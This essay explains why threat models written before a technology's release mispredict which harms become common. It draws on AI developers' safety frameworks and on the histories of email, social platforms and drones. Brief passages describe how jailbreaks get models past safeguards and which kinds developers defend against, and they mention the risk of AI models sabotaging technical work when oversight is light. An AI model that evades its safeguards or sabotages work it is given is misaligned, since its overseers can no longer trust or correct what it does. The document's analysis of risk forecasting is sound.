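# Why threat models made before deployment mispredict which harms become common

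## What does a threat model predict, and how can it be wrong?

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm with a system, by what steps, and to whom. The practice comes from cybersecurity and national security. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted it to decide, before releasing a system, which dangers to test for and which safeguards to build.

A threat model made before deployment is partly a forecast, because there is no record yet of the system in use. The harms that became common after release have often not been the ones at the top of the list. In 2022, OpenAI described misuse of its language models that it had not expected. Whether such a mismatch is a mistake depends on what the threat model was meant to predict, since a rare catastrophe can deserve the top place on a list of dangers even if it never happens.

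### What a threat model contains

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the shortest definition of threat models in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calling them "the specific ways that models might pose threats". One threat in the policy is that an AI system could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic damage. That description includes an actor (people with modest training), a capability (help with weapons work), a route (acquiring the weapon and using it) and a scale of damage. It does not specify the victims, presumably because a pandemic could reach anyone.

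Threat models for cyberattacks have to be more specific about victims. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, built theirs by combining lists of actors (from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states), targets (such as hospitals and banks) and attack types. This yielded 560 combinations, far too many to study, so they dropped implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. They favoured combinations that were prevalent in historical data and kept a few novel ones for variety. Each exclusion is a small prediction about who will attack whom.

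A threat model also predicts how an attacker would cause the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assumes that a non-expert who wanted to build a biological weapon would need months of work and dozens of exchanges with a model over several weeks. Anthropic therefore concentrates on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that work on many different questions without making the answers worse, and worries less about those that work only briefly. If a real attacker needed just one good answer, Anthropic would have predicted the right danger but focused its defences on the wrong jailbreaks.

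### How developers make one before release

According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, threat modeling typically starts from the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Teams identify these outcomes by studying past disasters like the Morris worm of 1988, surveying specialists and holding workshops. They then write scenarios and trace the steps an attacker must complete to find the bottlenecks where help from an AI model would matter most. Some also run tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated attack. Starting from the worst case makes sense for a team whose job is to prevent disasters, but the team may never consider harms that are individually small.

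Older industries have more formal ways to brainstorm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In the Structured What-If Technique, a group goes through guidewords such as "timing" and "amount" and asks what would happen if each went wrong. Fishbone analysis starts with a bad outcome and works back to its possible causes. Engineers developed many of these methods for bounded and fairly predictable systems, so they are harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which people can put to almost any use. Ready-made lists of AI risks help to reduce blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that they can look more complete than they are.

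Testing provides a different kind of evidence. Capability tests measure how well a model performs tasks relevant to a threat. In red teaming, experts attack the system or try to elicit harmful behaviour. Uplift studies compare how people perform with and without the AI. Anthropic ran one in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' scale, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as high, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as a threshold for stronger safeguards, and every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

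The company acknowledges that such a result settles little, because it does not know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. For common harms, a more important limit is that an uplift trial cannot measure how many people would want to try.

### Frequency, severity and expected harm

Prevalence is how often a harm occurs in a given population and period. Severity is how much damage one occurrence does. Expected harm is the frequency of a harm, or its probability if it is rare, multiplied by its severity. Murray and colleagues break the frequency down further, so that for deliberate misuse:

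expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 10,000 fraudsters each make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% of the attempts succeed. That produces 100,000 frauds a year. Doubling the number of fraudsters doubles the number of frauds, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Capability tests bear most directly on the last two terms of the formula. The first two depend heavily on motive, cost and opportunity, and a forecast of a common harm can easily get them wrong.

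To estimate any of these terms, forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often a kind of event happens in general, and then consider the details of the case. They take the base rate from a reference class, a set of past cases that they judge similar enough. The choice of class can matter a great deal. To estimate the likelihood of a chemical or biological attack, Anthropic looks to past terrorist attacks, which have been rare and have caused limited casualties. To estimate the possible damage, it looks to COVID-19, which cost the world trillions of dollars. Both comparisons are reasonable, but none of those attacks did nearly as much damage as COVID-19, so the history of terrorism gives no direct rate for the event that the company most fears.

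Marginal risk is the harm that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. If 90,000 of the 100,000 frauds would have happened anyway, the technology accounts for the other 10,000. Developers disagree about the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some compare their models with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or competitors' models. They warn that if the baseline keeps changing, each new model can seem to add little risk while the total rises. A comparison of feared and actual harms needs a simpler baseline, which is a world without the technology.

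The difference between a common harm and a large expected harm is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine a system that causes a petty harm 100,000 times a year, at a severity of 1. The expected harm is 100,000 units a year. Imagine that the same system could also cause a catastrophe, with a probability of 0.1% a year and a severity of one billion:

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 units a year

The catastrophe's expected harm is ten times as large, so a developer who wants to reduce expected harm is right to rank it first. At 0.1% a year, the chance that it doesn't happen in a decade is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99%. Anyone who checks the list after ten years will therefore almost certainly find a million petty harms and no catastrophe, even though the ranking was correct.

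The ranking is sensitive to the estimated probability. If the true probability is 0.01% a year, the two harms tie, and at 0.001% the petty harm is ten times worse. At all three probabilities, a decade would probably pass without the more severe harm, so experience will not soon show which figure is right. The ranking therefore rests on arguments about actors, routes and past cases. It also requires a common unit of severity. Murray and colleagues use dollars for cyberattacks, which works reasonably well there, but weighing deaths against stolen wages or months of harassment takes moral judgement as well as measurement.

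### What a ranking does and does not claim

Few published threat models contain numbers like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. None of the companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Some did set severity thresholds. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI, the developer of Grok, set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would find unacceptable.

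Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and sometimes reasons informally about which threats are both likely and highly damaging. It states its conclusions in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that AI systems act on goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can tell that the estimate rose, but not by how much.

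Murray and colleagues object to predictions that AI will "significantly" increase some harm because they are very hard to prove wrong. If a developer predicted a tenfold rise in damages and yearly damages did not change, the threat model would clearly need review. The same researchers concede that data on harms traceable to AI are scarce, and numbers without data behind them are only guesses. Even so, a wide range with a stated level of confidence would tell readers more than an adjective and let them check the forecast later.

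The order of a list can also reflect things other than likelihood or damage. Anthropic gives extra weight to threats that would come with little warning and to those where the work would also help against other threats. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains that frontier safety frameworks are mainly for harms that could be severe and large in scale, so the range of harms considered is narrow from the start. Reading a ranked list of dangers as a forecast of which harms will be most common is therefore an interpretation. Sometimes the authors invite it by writing that they expect a flood of something or that an abuse will become routine. When they do not, a critic who faults them for missing a common harm is testing a claim they did not make.

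### Five kinds of error

A threat model can still be wrong in at least five ways. It may omit a harm, rank it too low, rank it too high, give the wrong time for it, or name the wrong actor or victim. Showing any of these errors requires a copy of the threat model dated before the release, because people's memories of what they expected tend to shift once they know what happened.

Omission is the easiest error to establish, since a single well-documented case proves that a harm exists. It is harder to tell whether anyone foresaw the harm. An entry as broad as "misuse" covers nearly everything, so a harm can be on the list without anyone having foreseen it. Authors may also leave a harm out on purpose. Scams are not among the four categories of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's *Risk Report* because Anthropic deals with them under other policies, yet its *Threat Intelligence Report September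 2026* (2026) has a category for scams and fraud among the operations that the company disrupted. Unintended omissions are still likely. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that tests before release cover the failures that testers anticipate, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they studied had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

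Showing that a harm was ranked too low takes much more, because it requires the frequency and severity of that harm and of those ranked above it, in comparable units. Victim surveys and fraud reports to banks or the police can supply a rate if they cover a known population and period. Incident databases, the public collections of reported harms from AI systems, are much weaker evidence. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, cautions that the largest of them depends on journalism, so it over-represents cases that grab attention and hardly includes harms that build up gradually. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is not even agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Even a reliable high count would not be enough, because rank also depends on severity, and the 100,000 petty harms in the example above belong in second place despite being very common.

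If a threat model predicted that a harm would be frequent, a low count after years of wide use suggests that the prediction was too high. This only holds if somebody was looking for the harm in the places the count covers. Safeguards may also have kept the count low, in which case the warning was useful. A few years without a rare catastrophe provide almost no evidence about its risk. Evidence about the steps leading to it is more informative. It might show that fewer people want to attempt the attack than the threat model assumed, or that the stage AI was expected to make easier is as hard as ever. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, though the true risk could be well below it.

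An error of timing can be detected only if the forecast gives a date. Suppose experts predict a wave of forged videos at the next election, and it comes two elections later. Regular counts would make the delay visible, but until the wave came, the experts would seem to have ranked the harm too high. Many threat models tie the harm to a capability instead of a year. Anthropic, for instance, considers serious sabotage by AI models very unlikely as long as the models cannot reliably carry out complex technical work and people review what they do, but highly plausible once they work like senior technical staff with little oversight. To check such a forecast, one has to establish when the condition was met as well as when the harm began.

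The last kind of error is to predict the abuse correctly but misjudge the people involved. For example, a threat model might predict that a foreign intelligence service will clone a minister's voice, when the people who take up voice cloning are petty fraudsters who phone pensioners. A count of voice-cloning cases would seem to confirm the forecast, so the mistake shows up only in records of individual cases, such as prosecutions, victims' reports and investigations of abusive accounts. Developers of frontier AI may be at risk of this error now. The Frontier Model Forum reports that their cyber frameworks focus on unskilled attackers whom AI would make more dangerous, and generally set no thresholds for skilled, well-funded groups, although those groups may be able to do the most damage.

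## How did the feared and actual harms of email and social platforms differ?

Email's designers published dated notes about their concerns while they were still building the network. The founders of social platforms left no comparable record. The nearest thing to a threat model from before most of the world had joined is a long debate among American prosecutors and researchers about the dangers to children. It took place between 2006 and 2008, when MySpace and Facebook were a few years old and growing fast.

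### Whom the ARPANET's builders wanted to keep out

Network email began in the early 1970s on the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department. The network had 15 sites in 1971 and 37 in 1973, mostly universities, laboratories and contractors. David Clark, who led work on the internet's protocols in the 1980s, told The Washington Post in 2015 that the designers knew there were untrustworthy people but thought they could exclude them. For military traffic, the enemy was a foreign power listening in. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's main designers, worked with the National Security Agency in the 1970s on a secure version of the internet that stayed classified.

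The ARPANET's engineers generally trusted insiders. Alex McKenzie worked at Bolt Beranek & Newman, the firm that built the network's switching computers. He recalled in Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that the engineers were mostly dealing with "a bunch of people who were friendly". They also thought of the ARPANET as a prototype and assumed that somebody would later build a better network that avoided their mistakes. His colleague David Walden gave Xconomy a more practical reason for the trust, which was that anyone who misbehaved at one of the sites would have lost their job. Trusting insiders was sensible as long as the network stayed small, with a few dozen sites and an employer behind almost every user.

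McKenzie and Walden were looking back over half a century, so documents from the time are better evidence, and a few of the engineers who wrote them were more worried. In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, circulated a warning in the Requests for Comments, the numbered notes in which the network's engineers discussed its design. He reported that people who knew what they were risking had recently crashed at least two major computers on the network, and that two Los Angeles high-school students had obtained the master password of a third. Metcalfe blamed easily guessed passwords and dial-in telephone numbers that had spread too widely.

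*On the Junk Mail Problem* (Postel, 1975, RFC 706) described a different weakness. A computer on the ARPANET could not refuse messages, so it had to read everything that arrived. If another computer malfunctioned and sent a flood of messages, the recipient would waste processor time examining and discarding them, and the network would slow down for everyone.

Postel wanted a computer to be able to instruct its local switching computer to refuse messages from a particular source. The switching computer could keep a list of refused sources and discard their messages on arrival, but those messages would still have taken up network capacity. It could instead pass the refusal to the switching computer at the sender's end, which would block the messages there. A computer could count the undesired messages from each source and refuse any source whose rate passed a threshold.

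Postel's note describes two parts of the later spam problem. The recipient bears much of the burden of an unwanted message and needs a way to refuse it. But Postel had in mind faulty machines and sources that were "simply annoying". He did not mention advertisers, thieves or forged addresses. He mentioned mail only in the title, and his "messages" were any data that one computer sent to another.

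### From a sales message to business email compromise

The first well-known junk email came from an insider. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which had its own connection to the ARPANET, invited about 400 users to demonstrations of new machines. The military agency that ran the network called the message a flagrant violation of its rules, which reserved the ARPANET for government business. This was the kind of discipline Walden described, and it worked for a while. Thuerk later said the message had brought in millions of dollars in sales.

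Ten years later another insider did far more damage. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, partly through a security flaw in email delivery software that many of them used. A common but rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris does not seem to have meant to disable them, but the worm reinfected the same machines so often that they became unusable. Of all the later problems, this one comes closest to what Postel had described, a misbehaving program that uses up other people's processor time.

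Mass spam arrived in the 1990s, when the internet opened to commerce and to people with no employer to answer to. By about 2010, security companies estimated that spam made up close to 90% of all email. The share has since fallen, but Kaspersky (2026), which sells spam filters, still put it at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. That figure counts messages sent, most of which filters stop before anyone reads them. Some forecasters also misjudged how soon spam would be stopped. In January 2004, Bill Gates predicted that it would be solved within two years.

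Fraud was the costlier harm. In phishing, a criminal poses as a bank or other trusted organisation to get people to hand over passwords or money. APWG (2026), an industry group that tracks phishing, counted 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, up 10.1% from the first quarter. In business email compromise, the criminal poses as a company's executive or supplier, often using that person's real account, and persuades an employee to send a payment to the wrong place.

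The latest official figures on losses are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People reported losses of $20.877 billion in 2025. Phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints, far more than any other crime, but reported losses were only $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise drew 24,768 complaints and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, making it second only to investment fraud in money lost. The categories overlap, since criminals often use a stolen password to get into an executive's account.

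Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is closer to the break-ins that worried Metcalfe. It accounted for 3,611 complaints and $32 million in reported losses. That total understates the damage because the FBI generally leaves out lost business, time and equipment, and some victims report no loss at all. Complaint counts are also a poor measure of how common any of these crimes are, since many victims never contact the bureau.

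The ARPANET's builders made two of the five errors set out earlier. They named the wrong actor, because they expected trouble from outsiders and much of it came from people with legitimate accounts. They also seem to have omitted fraud, which neither Metcalfe nor Postel raised. In their defence, they had a fairly accurate picture of the people on a 37-site network, and McKenzie told Xconomy that nobody at the agency or its contractors in 1969 thought they were building a worldwide commercial system. They might well have foreseen these problems if they had foreseen who would join.

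### Did Postel predict spam?

Later readers praised the foresight of Postel's note. In a tribute soon after his death, a contributor to NANOG (1998), a mailing list for network operators, quoted it to illustrate his "great vision". A writer for CircleID (2008), a website about the internet's infrastructure, credited Postel with "predicting the rise of local blacklists and rate limiting". This praise doesn't establish that spam was predictable in 1975 or that the other engineers ignored the warning.

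Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once we know an outcome, how easy it was to foresee. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, the same year as Postel's note. He gave people an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different groups that it had ended in different ways, and asked how likely each ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know the result. People gave higher probabilities to whichever ending they had been told. In a companion study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher estimates than they had for events they believed had happened.

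Postel's dated note is reliable evidence of what he wrote, but it doesn't by itself show that spam was predictable. People went looking for it because spam had arrived, and it was one of about 700 in the series. If the great nuisance of the 1990s had been wiretapping or sabotage, they could probably have found a note about that instead. Spam was predictable only if a careful reader of all the notes in 1975 had good reason to rank it above the other dangers. Such a reason is hard to see, since the network barred commercial use and hardly anyone had access to it at home.

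If engineers had fully acted on Postel's warning, a site could have refused messages from a named computer. That would have given some protection against a flood like the one Morris caused. It would have been a clumsy defense against Thuerk's message, because refusing DEC's computer meant refusing everyone who used it. It would have done almost nothing against business email compromise, since the criminal may need only one plausible email from an account the victim already trusts. Postel identified a real weakness in the network, but his note doesn't show that the harms that became most costly were predictable.

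### Adult strangers and teenage peers

In the United States, the dominant fear about social platforms was that adult strangers would find children online, deceive them and meet them for sex. The alarm came after MySpace opened in 2003 and Facebook in 2004, but years before most teenagers carried smartphones. The television programme *To Catch a Predator* filmed men arriving for such meetings. *Online Threats to Youth* (Schrock and boyd, 2008) reports that 53% of American adults agreed in 2007 that online predators were a threat to the children in their own household.

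In early 2008, under an agreement between MySpace and a group of state attorneys general, the Internet Safety Technical Task Force began to study whether technology could make young people safer online. Harvard's Berkman Center directed it, and its members included social networks, child-safety groups and companies that sold age checks. *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008), the task force's report, described sexual predation by adults as a continuing concern, but concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by peers, were the most frequent threats that minors faced, online and offline.

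Schrock and boyd had reviewed the research for the task force. Much of the public alarm rested on a true statistic, that between one in seven and one in five young people received an online sexual solicitation in a year. Researchers had counted flirting and sexual harassment as solicitation. In a 2005 survey of 1,500 young people, those who had received a solicitation believed that 43% of the solicitors were under 18, 30% were between 18 and 25, and 9% were over 25. They couldn't tell the age of the other 18%. If 13% of young people received a solicitation and 9% of solicitors were over 25, then only about one young person in 85 was solicited by someone they believed was over 25. This estimate is rough because some young people received several solicitations and adults can lie about their age.

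Physical contact was rarer still. Four of the 1,500 reported sexual contact with an adult they had met online, and all four were 17-year-olds in relationships with adults in their early twenties. Two girls, aged 15 and 16, reported a sexual assault that followed from an online solicitation. Reports of sexual offences against children also fell by 53% between 1992 and 2006, as the internet spread.

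The evidence on bullying was more mixed than the task force's summary suggests. Estimates of the share of young people who had experienced it online ranged from 4% to 46%, depending on the definition, the sample and the period. At the low end, bullying was less common than solicitation of all kinds. Unwanted exposure to pornography, which the task force treated separately, affected 34% of the young people in the 2005 survey. The evidence much more strongly supports the narrower claim that, by almost any definition, a teenager was more likely to face harassment from people of about the same age than an approach from a middle-aged stranger.

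Even that does not settle which danger should have ranked first, because an assault is far more severe than most bullying. Two cases in 1,500 would mean tens of thousands among all Americans of that age, although an estimate based on two cases could easily be several times too high or too low. Bullying can also do serious damage. About a third of reported cases involved distress, and victims had higher rates of depression.

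Several attorneys general rejected the findings. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had helped set up the task force, called its research "outdated and inadequate" (Los Angeles Times, *Percentage of kids solicited on Web drops, report says*). He also complained that it had "downplayed the predator threat" and offered no specific plan for making the sites safer (Scientific American, *Social networking pedophilia*). In *Pennsylvania case study*, a post on a website for parents, Collier (2009) disputed that the research was outdated and pointed to a new study that put the risk of social networking in context.

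Blumenthal had a point about the age of the data. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force itself acknowledged that much of the research on police cases predated the rise of social networks, and the main survey was three years old in a market that changed every year. But he had no newer figures showing a greater danger. Stephen Balkam, who ran the Family Online Safety Institute, a task force member, told WNYC Studios that law enforcement officers deal with harrowing cases daily and so naturally see the problem differently. He thought it a pity that the attorneys general had not been involved from the start. He also noted that the companies selling age checks had a financial interest in a different conclusion. The social networks on the task force presumably had an interest in the conclusion it reached.

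Later evidence supports the task force on who the offenders were, but suggests that grooming by adults was not negligible. *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* (Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn, 2022) surveyed 2,639 people aged 18 to 28 about their childhoods. It found that 15.6% had experienced some form of online sexual abuse, mostly by partners, friends or acquaintances, and that 5.4% had experienced online grooming by an adult. The survey relied on memory, and only 20% of those invited completed it. Finkelhor had also been one of the task force's research advisers, so this was not a test by an outsider.

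Strangers have since become a threat through sextortion, which few people were discussing in 2008. A criminal obtains a sexual image of someone and threatens to publish it unless the victim sends money or more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, of which 11,316 came from people under 20. The victim often believes that the other person is about the same age. Schrock and boyd reviewed police cases in which only 5% of offenders had claimed to be as young as the victim, and concluded that serious deception was uncommon. That may have been true of those cases, but a criminal who only wants an image can keep lying about their age because they don't need to meet the victim.

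The FBI received 5,151 complaints about extortion and 1,053 about harassment or stalking from people aged 17 or under. These figures don't show that extortion has become more common than bullying, because teenagers bullied by classmates are unlikely to report it to the FBI.

From 2006 to 2008, the public feared the wrong actor and ranked harassment by peers too low. Whether it also ranked adult predators too high depends on how one weighs rare assaults against common cruelty. Hindsight bias is less of a concern here than with Postel, because researchers had already measured the neglected harm. *Online Victimization* (Finkelhor, Mitchell and Wolak, 2000), a national survey of young people, has a chapter on harassment and came out three years before MySpace opened, so anyone writing a threat model for a social network in 2003 could have found it. That chapter came last of the three on harms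 and ran six pages, compared with twelve for sexual solicitation.

### Scams in advertising

The attorneys general asked the 2008 task force only about minors, so it could not have been expected to find scams in advertising, which have since cost adults large sums. By the FBI's count, investment fraud cost Americans $8.65 billion in 2025, more than any other internet crime, and $7.2 billion of that went into fake cryptocurrency investments. The criminals typically make contact by text message, on social media, through adverts or on dating apps, then move the conversation to a private messaging service. The FBI does not break down the losses by method of contact, so its figures don't show how much people lost to scam adverts.

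Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or some $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. The figure is what advertisers paid Meta, and victims could have lost more or less than that.

One of the best-known public warnings came in April 2018, when Martin Lewis, a British personal finance journalist, sued Facebook over adverts that used his face to sell fraudulent investments. The scams were already common by then, so he was mostly reporting a harm rather than predicting one. The history of email offered a much earlier warning. When Facebook opened its advertising system to businesses in 2007, criminals had been using cheap mass messages to defraud people for more than a decade. Someone who used email as a precedent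 would have expected fraudsters to buy adverts as soon as these became cheap and easy to place.

This makes scam advertising the most predictable of the social-platform harms, and that conclusion doesn't depend on finding one person who foresaw it. The most likely error is that the harm was ranked too low. Advertising rules have long prohibited deception, so it would be surprising if nobody at Facebook had thought of it. Proof would require a risk assessment from 2007, and without one it is hard to tell whether the harm was ranked low or left out.

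### Incitement in Myanmar

Almost nobody in Myanmar was online in 2011. Within a few years, cheap mobile phones had brought millions onto Facebook, and for many of them it was practically the whole internet. Buddhist nationalists used it to spread hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. In August 2017, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission said in March 2018 that social media had played a determining role. That November, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using it to incite violence.

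People had warned Facebook for years about hate speech in Myanmar. Reuters reported in 2018 that Aela Callan, a journalist and researcher, had raised the problem with a senior Facebook executive in November 2013. In July 2014, a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In a talk at Facebook's headquarters in May 2015, David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, compared the platform's possible role to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide. At the beginning of 2015, according to Reuters, only two of the people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese.

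These warnings are much less open to the charge of hindsight than Postel's note. Several people independently warned Facebook, which could act, about a particular mechanism in a particular country, and the Mandalay riots were then a small example of what they feared. Facebook was hearing complaints about many countries, most of which did not go on to suffer mass atrocities, but hiring more Burmese speakers would have been a cheap precaution even if the chance of disaster had been low.

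In 2004, when Facebook was a website for American students, presumably nobody listed incitement to ethnic violence abroad among its possible harms. From 2013, the company ranked this risk too low. It also partly misjudged who would incite the violence. Much of the early concern was about extremist monks and the crowds they could stir up, while the army was running a network of covert pages that Facebook began to remove only in 2018.

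It is harder to say how much Facebook added to the violence. Persecution of the Rohingya began long before the platform existed, and the soldiers who burned the villages were acting under orders. The UN investigators had strong evidence that people used Facebook to spread hatred, but they could not know how many people would have died without it. Myanmar is also the one case here that resembles a catastrophe more than a common harm, so a count of incidents would be a poor measure of its importance.

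### Teenage mental health

Researchers still disagree about the size of the harm to teenage mental health, so it is hard to say what kind of error anyone made. Warnings are easy to find. A 1998 study by Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University followed 169 people in Pittsburgh through their first year or two online and found that those who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the researchers returned to the same households later, most of these effects had disappeared. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression".

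Depression also appears in the 2008 review by Schrock and boyd, but mainly as something that put young people at greater risk of harassment or solicitation, or as a result of being bullied. They gave little attention to the possibility that ordinary use of a social network could make a teenager unhappy without a bully or predator being involved. Threat models tend to start from an attacker, so they can miss this kind of harm.

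Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019 and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. An average that small could hide serious harm to a minority, and a correlation doesn't establish causation. In 2022 Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin got closer to a causal test. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't. Mental health worsened at the colleges that had it. Those students used an early version of the site, and it's unclear how far the result applies to a 13-year-old watching short videos.

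Among teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32% told Instagram's researchers that the app made them feel worse, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the whole population. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s.

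If Haidt is right, the experts of 2008 barely mentioned the most widespread harm that social platforms have done to the young. That oversight mattered much less if the effect is as small as Orben and Przybylski found, in which case people today overrate the harm. The early warnings aren't good evidence for either view. Schrock and boyd noted that adults had voiced similar fears about earlier technologies, so someone was almost bound to warn that this one would be bad for children.

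## How did the feared and actual harms of drones differ?

Early fears about drones are better documented than those about email or social platforms, because governments already regulated aircraft and had to decide how to handle a new kind. Camera drones became consumer goods around 2013, when the Chinese company DJI launched its Phantom. Over the next five years, legislators passed laws against drone spying, aviation authorities tried to prevent collisions, and security officials warned of terrorist attacks.

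### What officials feared

Thirteen US states passed drone laws in 2013. Many of these laws required police to get a warrant before using a drone to gather evidence. Texas also made it an offence for private individuals to photograph people or their land from a drone for surveillance.

In December 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made hobbyists register if they flew a drone weighing more than 250 grams. Pilots' reports of near misses were a main reason for the rule, but the FAA's task force based the weight threshold on the danger to people on the ground. It assumed that an object falling with 80 joules of energy, roughly what a 250-gram drone has at 25 metres per second, had a 30% chance of killing anyone it hit. After allowing for how often drones fail and how many people are outdoors beneath them, the task force expected fewer than one death in 20 million flight hours.

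Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University assessed the risk of drones hitting aircraft by comparing drones to birds. In *Do Consumer Drones Endanger the National Airspace?* (2016), they estimated from records of wildlife strikes that a 2-kilogram drone would damage an aircraft about once in 1.87 million years of continuous flight. If Americans flew such drones for a total of 10 million hours a year, there would be one damaging collision about every 1,600 years.

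The fear of chemical attack had a precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had bought two remote-controlled helicopters for spraying but crashed them in tests. In April 2015, a man protesting against nuclear power landed a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, where nobody noticed it for about two weeks. In September 2017, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told the Senate that he expected terrorist drone attacks to reach the United States "imminently". Two months later, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that terrorists might bring drones and chemical agents from foreign battlefields to other countries.

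### Spying and collisions

There is no good count of how often police officers or neighbours have used drones to spy on people. British police forces recorded 3,456 drone incidents in 2016, almost three times as many as in 2015, but the total combined privacy complaints with quarrels between neighbours, smuggling and near misses. The legislators of 2013 were right that American police departments would adopt drones widely.

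Sightings near airports are much better documented. Pilots, police and members of the public reported 601 to the FAA between April and June 2026, according to *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026). That was nearly double the first-quarter number, but the rise was mostly seasonal, since there were 617 reports in the same months of 2025. Fourth-quarter reports fell from 382 in 2019 to 304 in 2025. Americans were still registering about 10,500 new drones a month in 2025, according to FAA figures quoted by Unmanned Airspace, so the number of sightings per drone has probably fallen.

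A sighting is also weak evidence of a drone. In June 2026, the crew of a United Airlines flight reported a possible drone on their approach to Newark, but investigators found no evidence of one. Three days later, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York's JFK airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. In 2016, after a British Airways pilot reported a drone strike at Heathrow, a government minister suggested the object might have been a plastic bag.

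Some collisions were real. In September 2017, a drone hit a US Army helicopter near New York after its operator had lost sight of it. In January 2025, another made a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. Both aircraft landed safely, and no airliner seems to have crashed because of a small civilian drone. Those who feared frequent disasters were therefore wrong, but Dourado and Hammond also underestimated the risk. Even if Americans flew ten times as many hours as in the example above, their estimate would imply far fewer than two damaging collisions in a decade. Birds were a poor reference class in at least one respect, because people fly drones towards wildfires to film them, and firefighting planes are flying there too.

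### Gatwick and the European closures

Fear of a collision was itself enough to disrupt air travel. On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at London's Gatwick airport reported drones near the runway, and the airport stopped flights. It stayed closed for about 30 hours, which affected 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers (Thompson, 2019, *Gatwick drone inquiry has ‘no lines of inquiry’ left to pursue*).

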